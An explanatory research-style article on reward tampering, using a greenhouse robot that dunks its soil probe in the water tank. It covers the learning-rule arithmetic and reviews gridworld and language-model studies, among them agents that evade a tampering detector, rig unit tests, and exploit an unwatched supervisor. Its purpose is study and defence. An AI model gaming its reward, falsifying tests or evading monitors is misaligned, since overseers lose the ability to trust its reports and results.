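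PPO and its relatives also limit how far one update can change the probability of a sampled action. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training language models, gives an example with the usual limit of 20%. In one update, an action's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, but it can rise from 0.9 to 0.999 without hitting the limit. The limit therefore delays the habit while tampering is rare but hardly affects it once tampering is common. Starting from a probability of 0.005, tampering would need at least 26 updates to pass one half, compared with three in the example without a limit.

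*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% to help unlikely but useful actions become more common. The same change would lower the minimum number of updates for tampering to 19. *POPE* (2026), which studies language models on hard problems, adds that a few updates under a loose limit make the model's choices more varied but cannot shift the full probability onto a rare success. An agent might therefore explore more widely after first discovering tampering, before any habit forms.

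Normalisation can stop recovery in GRPO, a common method that *DAPO* builds on. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all attempts get the same reward, the update is zero. This happens when every attempt in a group tampers successfully. It also happens if an engineer repairs the sensor and every attempt still tries to tamper, because they all fail equally. Correction requires a group with at least one honest attempt. With 16 attempts per group and 0.1% of attempts honest, that is about one group in 63.

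### How replay and bootstrapping spread the value

The Q-learning update uses the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, which researchers call bootstrapping, so the value of tampering spreads back to the actions that lead to it. If having the probe at the tank is worth 1,000 and γ is 0.9, being one step away is worth about 900, two steps away 810 and ten steps away 349. If ordinary work is worth 10, going to the tank has a higher value than working from up to 43 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the values of both tampering and work grow tenfold and the distance extends to 458 steps, so a robot could learn to cross the whole greenhouse to reach the tank.

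Without replay, credit for a reward spreads slowly to the actions that led to it. The first time the robot grips the probe, lifts it, swings the arm and releases the probe over the tank, the update raises the value of only the release. The swing gains value the next time the robot swings the probe over the tank, and the lift gains value later still. With replay, the algorithm can update all four moves from one stored success.

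The order in which an agent replays stored experiences greatly affects how fast it learns. Schaul and colleagues built an artificial task with a row of n states, in which a random agent reaches the only reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The stored data contained one success among many failures. Replaying experiences in an ideal order made learning exponentially faster than replaying them at random. They approximate this order with prioritised replay, which gives every new experience top priority and afterwards replays experiences with large TD errors more often.

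A tampered reward is the kind of experience that such a system selects. In the one-state example, its first TD error is 107. With Schaul and colleagues' setting for proportional prioritisation, and without error clipping, the algorithm would initially pick it about 16 times as often as an experience with an error of 1. With a correction that shrinks the updates from frequently chosen experiences, the extra weight from prioritisation would be about fivefold at the start of training and would disappear on average once the correction is fully on. Schaul and colleagues warn that prioritisation by error is sensitive to noise spikes, which bootstrapping can make worse. They expect a variant that uses only the rank of each error to be more robust to outliers.

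Replay also keeps training the agent on the old reward after a repair. Suppose the buffer contains some tampered experiences with a reward of 100 and some later ones with a reward of 0, and the algorithm trains on all of them equally. Tampering looks better than work until its average stored reward falls to 1, the reward for work, which takes 99 unrewarded tries for each rewarded one. A week of tampering would therefore take nearly two years of failures to outweigh. DQN's buffer held the latest million experiences, which would cover 19 years at one per ten-minute reading, so the robot's tampered experiences would stay in a buffer that size for years after the repair. Engineers can delete them, but first have to identify them.

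### What the reward gets attached to

The update formulas describe how much value an action gains, but a neural network may attach that value to something other than "putting the probe in the tank". The reward of 100 arrived after the robot swung its arm to the left, the probe touched water, and the reading rose. The network could learn to predict high reward from any of these events, and the robot's later behaviour depends on which ones it uses.

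An agent typically learns to value noticeable events that came shortly before its rewards. Turner's robot learned to value dealing with trash, but the event could also be something closer to the reward, such as the press of a button on the wall. An agent that values the press might take control of the button. But it wouldn't necessarily open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it knew how the wiring worked, because that would destroy the button.

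One accidental attempt could change that. Turner accepts that a robot becomes more likely to hit its button again after hitting it once by accident, and the same applies to shorting the wire.

It is debatable how reliably training produces an agent that values the button and ignores the wire. A simple agent might value a video of the button as much as the button itself. A continual learner would correct this mistake, because watching the video brings no reward. But a more capable agent might trace the reward past the button to the wire and then to its own circuits. It might still value only the button if it learned to do so before it knew about the wire, or its values might shift toward the wire and circuits as it learned more.

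In the greenhouse, the repair needed depends on what the robot has learned to value. If it values one particular arm movement, covering the tank may be enough. If it values water around the probe, it may look for a bucket. If it values a high reading, which is part of the information it receives at each step, it may also value any other method that raises the reading. An engineer could test this by covering the tank, leaving a bucket nearby, and watching where the robot takes the probe.

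### A blocked sensor stays blocked

In the one-state example, the robot has to repeat the tampering. In the greenhouse, one successful act is enough, because the probe stays in the tank. The robot then receives a reward of 100 whether it waters the beds, stands still or knocks over a tray of seedlings. The reward no longer depends on how good its actions are, so it doesn't help preserve the robot's watering skills.

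The robot also has little reason to return the probe to the bed. In the earlier numbers, leaving it in the tank is worth 1,000. Moving it to the bed for one reading is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901, even if the robot can put it back in the tank immediately afterwards. The few exploratory moves that pull the probe out might provide some soil data, but the learned policy would put it back. The 459 unrewarded tries cannot begin until someone changes the physical setup.

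Because of the same persistence, restoring the software doesn't fully undo the problem. Suppose the team notices the tampering on Friday and restores Monday's network weights. If the probe is still in the tank, the restored policy goes back to watering and receives a reward of 100 for it. If the team moves the probe but keeps the replay buffer, the algorithm trains the old network on Friday's tampered experiences, and eight replays of one of them may be enough to flip its preference. Running averages used for normalisation also carry over unless someone resets them. If the robot bent a bracket on its way to the tank, Monday's policy explores a greenhouse where the tank is easier to reach.

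### Why more rewards of the same kind do not reveal the tampering

A longer record of readings doesn't solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues make this precise in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a true reward for each state. It adds a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state. In state s, the agent observes

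observed reward = Cₛ(true reward)

The corruption function C maps the true reward to the reward the agent observes. Where the sensor works correctly, C leaves the reward unchanged. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. Ordinary noise averages out over many observations, but this error doesn't, because it is the same every time.

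"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy that knows which world it is in. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any policy could have.

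The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the original world, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, a probe in the bed correctly reads 0.35, while a probe in the tank reads 1 although the true reward is 0. In the mirror world, every true reward is one minus the original, so the true reward is 0.65 in the bed and 1 in the tank. A different corruption function makes the readings 0.35 and 1 again. The robot gets the same record in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

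The agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, whatever it does. If it always stays at the bed, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.35 per step in the mirror world. If it always goes to the tank, the losses are reversed. A policy that splits its time equally loses 0.175 per step in each world, and no policy can do better in the worst case.

People don't take the mirror world seriously because they know that a soil probe belongs in soil, but that knowledge comes from outside the reward record. Everitt and colleagues also show that some general restrictions are not enough. They consider an agent that knows that only a few states can be corrupt and tries to maximise true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence of it. In a class of worlds they construct with n potentially corrupt states, the agent's long-run regret can still be 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 for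 ten states, because it can't tell which high rewards are false.

They trace the difficulty to self-observation, meaning that an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state. If the tank corrupts its own reading, no reading from anywhere else will contradict it. Their remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about one state while in another. In a small example, there are two states, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary learner that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second is left with three possible combinations of true rewards. A decoupled learner that receives the same report about both states from each state can rule out all but one combination, because the report could be false only if both states were corrupt.

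More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn all the true rewards when each state is observable either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. With one corrupt state, this requires at least three states to observe from. In the greenhouse, a safe source might be a person who occasionally inspects the seedlings, or a camera outside the arm's reach. Everitt and colleagues conclude that careful human evaluations and stories about human values could meet these conditions in realistic settings. Inferring the reward from a supervisor's actions is less reliable, because the agent may misperceive those actions in the corrupt state.

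The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. A probe lying at the bottom of the tank, out of the robot's reach, breaks this condition. So the outside information has to arrive without the robot's help. For an update gate to use it, it also has to arrive before the experience changes the policy.

### When the habit does not form

A single large reward doesn't always create a lasting habit. In the one-state example, a one-time reward raises the estimate to 12.7 at a step size of 0.1, but the robot returns to work after 24 more tries bring no reward. A fault that gives one false reading and then clears would have the same effect, unless a replay buffer keeps training the robot on that reading.

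A penalty for each use can also make tampering unattractive. It would have to exceed 99 in the example, or 65 per reading in the greenhouse, where tampering raises the reward from 35 to 100. In Metoyer's simulated task, a much smaller penalty per press was enough to restore the intended behaviour. But a designer has to detect tampering to penalise it, and a penalty for moving the probe may offset little of the benefit. If the probe then stays in the tank, that single penalty would have to exceed the whole long-run gain, which is 990 in the example.

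Capping the reward usually delays the habit rather than preventing it. In the greenhouse at γ = 0.9, work that earns 35 per reading is worth 350. If the robot starts with an estimate of 70 for tampering and uses a step size of 0.1, it needs 16 tampered readings of 100 before it prefers the tank. Capping the reward at 40 raises this to 39 readings. Only a cap at 35 or below removes the advantage of tampering, and then the robot can't earn more by watering better than it already does.

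Agents may fail to learn the task even when the total reward from tampering is capped. In Metoyer's experiments, agents could collect only a small, fixed amount of reward from tampering per episode, and solving the task would have given them more. Most still failed to learn the task, but their policies stayed close to random and never settled into a clear tampering habit.

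## Experiments with tampering actions in small simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can give an agent a tampering action, let it learn, and compare its observed reward with the true reward. These experiments can test whether early successes at tampering turn into a habit, as the learning rules predict. Some agents did form the habit, but in the most detailed study, most agents with a tampering action never settled on any clear behaviour, including tampering.

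### The first worlds with a tampering action

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid worlds, each at most ten cells by ten. The agent moves one cell at a time and sees a reward. The true reward is a second score, called the performance function, which the agent can't see. In the tomato-watering world, the agent earns reward for plants that look watered, but it can also use a bucket to make them all look watered.

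Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the set of worlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect a high observed reward, but they did badly on the performance function in worlds where the two scores differ. The researchers had expected this, because neither agent has a mechanism for dealing with the difference.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and gave them to four language models without stating the goal. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct showed no gap, scoring 5.0 on both. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model in this world, so they could not see whether using the bucket becomes a habit.

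In Rocks and Diamonds, a world that Everitt and colleagues used to analyse reward tampering, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the reward as the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In the version with tampering, the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the program itself by stepping on tiles that set the reward for each type of object. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to 1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues worked out that this behaviour is optimal but did not train an agent to find it. Later experiments with Modification-Considering Value Learning, a method for screening updates, reuse some of Everitt and colleagues' worlds.

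Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted a neuroscience model of drug addiction to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives a larger reward than a seed but lengthens the snake much more, which makes it harder to steer. They trained a Q-learning agent on an 8×8 board 20 times in each of three conditions. A seed always gave a reward of 20. In the control condition, the drug gave no reward and added no length. In the other two conditions, it gave a reward of 30 and added four cells, or gave a reward of 120 and added eight.

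After the same amount of training, the control agents scored much higher than the agents with a rewarding drug, which levelled off early. This is weak evidence of addiction, though. The agents with the rewarding drug ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. Their game was also harder, because the control snake didn't grow when it ate the drug.

Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that they consider sufficient for addiction:

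(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here k is the drug's reward divided by a seed's, n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. With their values of γ = 0.9, n = 8 and L₀ = 4, the condition holds only if the drug's reward is more than 55 times a seed's. Their strongest drug gave only six times a seed's reward, so the experiment does not test this condition, although they state that the experiment meets it. The drug also leaves the reward signal intact, so this case is closer to a badly chosen metric than to sensor tampering.

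### Moving the blocks that store the reward

The clearest tampering habit appeared in REALab, the platform that stores the reward as the distance between two movable blocks. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples give a reward of 1 each. A large one gives 10, but it lies behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a floor sensor, and taking that apple ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored reward ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

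An agent that learned from the stored reward tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average true return of 1.0. Kumar and colleagues describe it going straight to the blocks and carrying them off, ignoring the apples. An agent trained on the true reward, which it could not alter, averaged 14.8. It still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it gained nothing by doing so, so 6% is a rough baseline for accidental tampering.

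Uesato and colleagues also tried a neural network that detects tampering. It lowered the reward when it detected possible tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector ended 98% of the episodes of a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent took longer to start tampering than the standard agent, but it eventually tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector.

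In the paper's own remedy, decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and the score changes only the probability of the scored action. The supervisor's score has to account for long-term consequences, so the agent maximises only the next score, with a discount factor of γ = 0.

Suppose the supervisor gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, and each act of tampering adds 99 to the reported score. A standard learner receives 99 for tampering and 1 for work. If a decoupled learner tampers half the time, the extra 99 arrives in half of all steps, whichever action is being scored. Its average score is therefore 50.5 for work and 49.5 for tampering, which keeps work's correct lead of 1.

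Tampering changes a true score d to d + c, where c depends on the state of the world but not on the question. Uesato and colleagues prove that under this assumption, the average policy-gradient update is the same as it would be without tampering. The update contains c multiplied by a term for the action in the question. That term is independent of c and averages zero, so the product also averages zero.

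| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Stored reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
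| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval and short-sightedness produced much of the improvement, even without decoupling. An agent that maximises only the next score has no reason to cross the room to the blocks. It tampered when collecting apples happened to bring it next to a block. Short-sightedness would help less in the greenhouse, where the robot holds the probe as part of its job.

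The figures are averages over two training runs per agent. The approval came from a network already trained on the task with the true reward, so the supervisor could give the right answer from the start. The assumption about c is also restrictive. If a probe is in the tank and every score comes back as 100, the decoupled agent is not pushed towards tampering, but it also stops learning. And if the agent has influenced the supervisor to approve of tampering in particular, the false part of the score depends on the question and the proof no longer applies.

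### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer tests a reward that imitates drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step until a matching event reduces it. The total drive D is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which D falls, and it is negative when D rises. Designers add such rewards to help an agent make progress before it has found its goal.

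The agents learned with PPO in DoorKey, a simulated task in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and falls slightly with each step the agent takes. Metoyer changed one of the seven actions, which normally does nothing, so that it set all three needs to zero, which falsifies the input to the reward program. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of its two million training steps.

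Adding the reset action cut the number of runs that solved the task from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. The runs covered two rates of need growth, each with and without advantage normalisation, and the reset action greatly reduced success in all four combinations. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the count fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20, although Metoyer had predicted 6.

The satisfaction reward helped as long as the agent couldn't tamper with it. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. Adding the satisfaction reward at the slower growth rate raised this to 20 of 20. Adding the reset action as well cut it to 1 of 20, fewer than with the task reward alone.

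### Why giving up the task did not pay

In the earlier arithmetic, tampering was worth a hundred times as much as work, so an agent that switched to tampering was maximising its observed reward. Metoyer's agents had no such excuse. Over an episode of T steps, the satisfaction rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. D can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75.

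An agent that presses the reset action at the start collects all 0.75 at once. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step and nothing else reduces it, after 40 steps each need is at 0.25 and D is at 0.19, so the agent has gradually lost 0.19. By pressing again, it only recovers that 0.19. Discounting doesn't raise the limit, because each loss comes before the gain that offsets it.

An agent that doesn't succeed can therefore collect at most 0.75 in total per episode, however often it presses. Metoyer compared this limit with the totals from routes that solve the task in 200 sampled layouts of each world. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best route in every DoorKey layout collected a discounted total of at least 1.46. These routes used the reset action once or twice and then went to the goal. The agents that failed collected about 0.7.

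Metoyer made this comparison after the experiments. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, while the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area of cells. But the limited view alone can't explain the failures, because agents with the same view solved the task when they had no reset action.

### The agents did not form a firm tampering habit

In the four DoorKey settings with the reset action, the agents' policies were typically close to random at the end of training, which doesn't support the idea that they learned to press reset constantly. Researchers measure how random a policy is by its entropy, which is 1.946 for seven equally likely actions. The median entropy in these settings was between 1.84 and 1.94. Without the reset action, the medians ranged from 0.07 to 1.14.

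An agent that chooses at random presses the reset action on 14.3% of steps. At the slower rate of need growth, the trained agents pressed it on 6.1% of steps with normalisation and 9.6% without. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 27.0% with normalisation and 18.9% without. All 80 runs met Metoyer's definition of a tamperer, which is at least one press per episode, but Metoyer points out that a random agent would easily meet it too. Metoyer prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task, while its press rate adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

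Forgetting doesn't explain most of the failures either. Half of the agents had reached the goal at least once within about the first 27,000 steps, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first partly learned the task. Near the end of training, the agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that even an agent acting almost at random presses often enough to keep its needs low, and so collects most of the available 0.75. From the remaining feedback, it mostly learns when to press. With normalisation, the frequent relief from presses may also mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. With normalisation on, the press rate rose early in training, to 25% of steps at the slower growth rate and 71% at the faster one, before falling to its final level. These agents came closest to the habit predicted by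 the arithmetic during that early peak.

A firmer habit appeared in agents without the reset action. When the needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, because each pick-up relieved one need. At a growth rate of 1/20, such agents spent about half or more of their actions on this, even though the needs they neglected made their total satisfaction reward negative. In one set of runs at a rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 agents formed the habit with normalisation and none of 60 did without it. The habit didn't persist in KeyCorridor. Although the habit involves no tampering, it shows that an agent can keep up a behaviour that loses reward under its own training signal.

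### What a price on tampering changed

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, at the slower growth rate and with normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

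With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, the agents went back to solving the task in every run, though they learned more slowly than they did without a reset action. In a simplified version of the world, the best possible agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, because pressing adds so little to the reward it can get by solving the task. Such a small penalty is enough only because the total satisfaction reward is capped, unlike the reward from a probe left in the tank. Metoyer's program also registered every press without error.

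Metoyer is the sole author of the study, which covers two tasks and essentially one configuration of one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards random choices, which could matter a lot for agents whose choices stayed so close to random. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds and, from the third round on, recorded a digital fingerprint of the file. But no outside service recorded the times, so readers have to rely on Metoyer for them. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, including one that a penalty of 0.1 would leave the task unsolved in most runs. The paper reports all nine failures and 13 corrections, which makes it easier to see which claims depend on explanations added afterwards.

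### A reward found by search had the same weakness

Metoyer's hand-designed reward may have been poor, so *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used a program to search for a better one. Each candidate reward had twelve adjustable numbers, which set how much the agent valued new views, pick-ups, drops and opening or closing things, and how these needs were relieved and grew back. An adaptive search and a purely random one used 1,560 training runs in total, none of which included a reset action. Metoyer kept one reward from each search, chosen for how well it helped agents learn two tasks.

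The reward from the adaptive search also helped agents learn a third task that neither search had used. But when Metoyer retrained agents with this reward in DoorKey, all 20 runs solved the task when no reset action was available, and 4 of 20 did when one was. Adding the reset action lowered average success over all of training from 83% to 14%, compared with 29% for agents that had only the task reward.

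Behaviour was similar too. Towards the end of training, the agents with a reset action took it on 7.9% of steps, again less often than a random agent would. Their average entropy was 1.52, so they were less random than the agents in the first study but much less decisive than the agents without the action, whose average entropy was 0.39.

This time, Metoyer posted the protocol in a public, timestamped repository before the search began. In it, Metoyer predicted the collapse by calculating that the first press would yield 0.64, which is more than zero. The result strengthens the first study, but it isn't an independent replication because the author, the learning algorithm and the task are the same. Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur in its training worlds, and recommends including in those worlds any exploits that designers can anticipate.

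### Settling on a strategy before finding a safer one

Metoyer calls Çağatan and Zhao's study the closest earlier result. After testing language models in the text gridworlds, they trained smaller ones in the same worlds with GRPO and found that the models locked into rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. The training produced a gap between observed reward and hidden score that the untrained versions, which scored near the bottom, had not shown.

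In the Boat Race world, the agent should go round a circuit and earns reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow. The models with seven and fourteen billion parameters got an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. In another world, Absent Supervisor, the models took a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present.

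Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Giving credit for single steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did a longer record of past moves. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. A small bonus for varied choices had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

They blame the models' initial competence, because the models find a nearby reward at once and stop looking. But more exploration might not have helped in either world. In Absent Supervisor, as Metoyer notes, the exploit also scores higher on the reward that the models train on. In Boat Race, a larger untrained model that completed nearly perfect laps had an observed reward of about 24. If the training episodes were as long as in that test, going back and forth earned almost as much reward, so the models had little reason to switch even if they had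 tried a lap.

Island Navigation is better evidence of lock-in, because its observed reward is the same as its hidden score. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 50, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The models with up to seven billion parameters learned to walk into the water, since drowning early lost fewer points than wandering. They would have scored far higher by reaching the goal but didn't learn to go there, although one run with a fourteen-billion-parameter model did.

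These models settled on a definite strategy, whereas Metoyer's agents with a reset action stayed close to random. A tampering action can therefore interfere with learning without becoming a habit. Early timing doesn't fully explain the firm habits either. Metoyer predicted that agents would pick up and drop the key less if they started near the goal early in training, but 10 of 20 still formed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

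### One keystroke, a fresh start and no overseer

Metoyer's agents could tamper with a single action that was always available, so their results provide almost no evidence about how long discovery takes when tampering requires several movements. Single-action tampering can still be realistic, though. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent choosing among high-level commands can start a long sequence of movements with one choice. A greenhouse robot with a command such as "place the probe at this position" could reach the tank with one unlucky choice of position. REALab's agents had to walk to the blocks and move them, but they had about 100 million steps to learn this.

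The worlds also reset at the start of each episode. Metoyer's agents begin with their needs back at 0.5, and REALab's agents begin with the blocks back in place. Each reset gives the agent another chance to experience the task with an accurate signal. A robot that leaves its probe in the tank doesn't get that chance until someone moves the probe, so the simulated results may understate how hard it is to recover.

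Most of these worlds also had no monitoring for tampering. REALab had a detector, but it was present from the start of training and didn't change while the agent learned to evade it. No one in these studies discovered the tampering after a delay, disabled it and let the same agent continue learning. The experiments therefore don't test the earlier calculation that a few hours of tampering can take days to unlearn.

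## What language-model training runs show about timing

Language-model training runs show more clearly than the simulated worlds how long an exploit stays rare and how fast it then spreads. Developers often train a model to write code by running tests on its attempts and rewarding those that pass, and some models learn to falsify the tests instead of solving the problem. Researchers can label every attempt as honest or exploiting and track the share of exploiting attempts from one update to the next. They can also repeat the whole run, which is hardly possible with a greenhouse.

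### How a rare behaviour spreads

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the company Prime Intellect on its own small experiments, measures this with a planted exploit. A language model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received extra reward whenever a story contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each of six words had its own training run.

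| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

If each step used 128 stories, the batch size in these experiments, the waiting-time formula puts the first "Tuesday" at about five steps into those 100. The rest of the delay came afterwards, while rewarded stories were still a small share of each update. Discovering a behavior can therefore take much less time than making it a habit, especially with large batches, where each find has less effect on the update.

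The last part of the process was fast. In further runs with the word "silver", its share rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit with a nonzero probability, however rare. The data support this only down to a rate of about one story in 600. An exploit with odds of one in a billion might never occur during training.

### What sets the onset in SimHack

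*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers a much larger set of runs, with 325 runs under 33 training recipes and over 19.3 million sampled attempts. A recipe is a starting model, an order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

In most of the runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would check the model's code, but didn't include its definition. The model could write its own version, and the reward program would accept the result. In 20 runs, the loophole was instead that the model could memorise the example answers in the problem statement. Passing the real tests or using the loophole earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5.

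Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first training step at which at least half the attempts exploit the loophole. They count as exploits both failed efforts to rig the tests and correct solutions that come with a rigged test. The onset therefore measures how common the behaviour is, which may differ from how much reward it brings.

A starting policy that exploited the loophole more often than another before training could still take longer to reach the halfway point, so the starting rate did not determine the onset. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's table, where only the rewarded word changed between runs. The starting rate predicts the onset much less well when the model or the recipe changes too.

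Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed in onset, because each run samples different attempts and learns from them. For each of eight recipes with ten runs, Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, but it reached 44.5% for the recipe that put the most exploitable problems last.

More attempts per problem led to an earlier onset. Suppose one attempt in a thousand exploits the loophole. A step with 16 problems and 16 attempts at each has a 23% chance of containing at least one exploit, and with 64 attempts at each the chance is 64%. But the larger step uses four times as many attempts, so an onset after fewer steps may not mean fewer attempts. For a robot that learns alone, the relevant measure is the number of attempts.

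The order of problems had a large effect on when exploitation began. Deng and colleagues designed several orders to delay it, chose four of them using simulations, then trained real models on them. On average, exploitation began 96.6% later than under four baseline orders of the same problems, and the rate of honest, correct solutions before that point was slightly higher. One baseline put easy problems first and led to exploitation earlier than many of the others, so the delay relative to a random order alone could be different. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with the exploit.

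### How the simulator updates its predictions

SimHack itself is a small program that predicts the onset without training the target model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt solves the problem honestly, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws random attempts from these probabilities for the problems that the recipe schedules. It then updates the probabilities:

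Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) · Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

Sₜ is the table of probabilities at step t, and Bₜ is the batch of attempts the program has just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that are already there, while β adds new ones. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the result so that the probabilities for each problem add up to 1. Attempts count for more when their reward is far from the average for the same problem, as in GRPO. (The working version applies the rule to log-odds instead of probabilities and smooths the changes over time.)

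Both terms depend on the whole batch, so an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on problems that weren't in the batch. In the runs where models could memorise examples, plain wrong answers that happened to fit the examples were fairly common at first, and clear hard-coding was rare but came to dominate. In one attempt at a problem with one of the strongest estimated effects on others, the code simply returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid.

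Deng and colleagues fitted the program to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with four billion. The average error was 11.3%, less than half the error from five real runs of each recipe. One recipe had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because no run reached the onset, so every run was assigned the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the program and 26.9% for the real runs.

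The program needs reference runs from the same environment. It estimates its starting probabilities from many attempts at each problem (1,024 in the main set of runs), and if none of those attempts exploits the loophole, it substitutes a small positive probability. It can therefore predict how a known exploit will spread, but it cannot estimate when a model will find one that nobody has seen.

### Exploits that training did not find

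*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports two settings in which the exploit never took hold. A language model answered open-ended questions, and a second model scored the answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). In each run, the researchers added a bonus for one feature: certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions.

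The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight settings, with onsets between steps 68 and 478. (Onset here is the point where the bonus and the feature both pass set thresholds, so these steps aren't comparable with SimHack's.) In the other two settings, warm closings in instruction following and the fixed format in health answers, the model didn't learn this before training ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the model to find and that it would learn them with much longer training, but they didn't test this.

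When the model answered health questions, the same warm closings began at step 68, the earliest onset of all. A tampering action can likewise be rare in one greenhouse and common in another, so a long trial in which the agent never discovers it is weak evidence about a site with a different layout.

Features that often appeared in good answers early in training had earlier onsets. This pattern comes from only six runs, but a plausible explanation is that rewards for good work also strengthen whatever accompanies it. In the greenhouse, rewards for good watering would likewise keep the robot in practice at gripping and lifting the probe.

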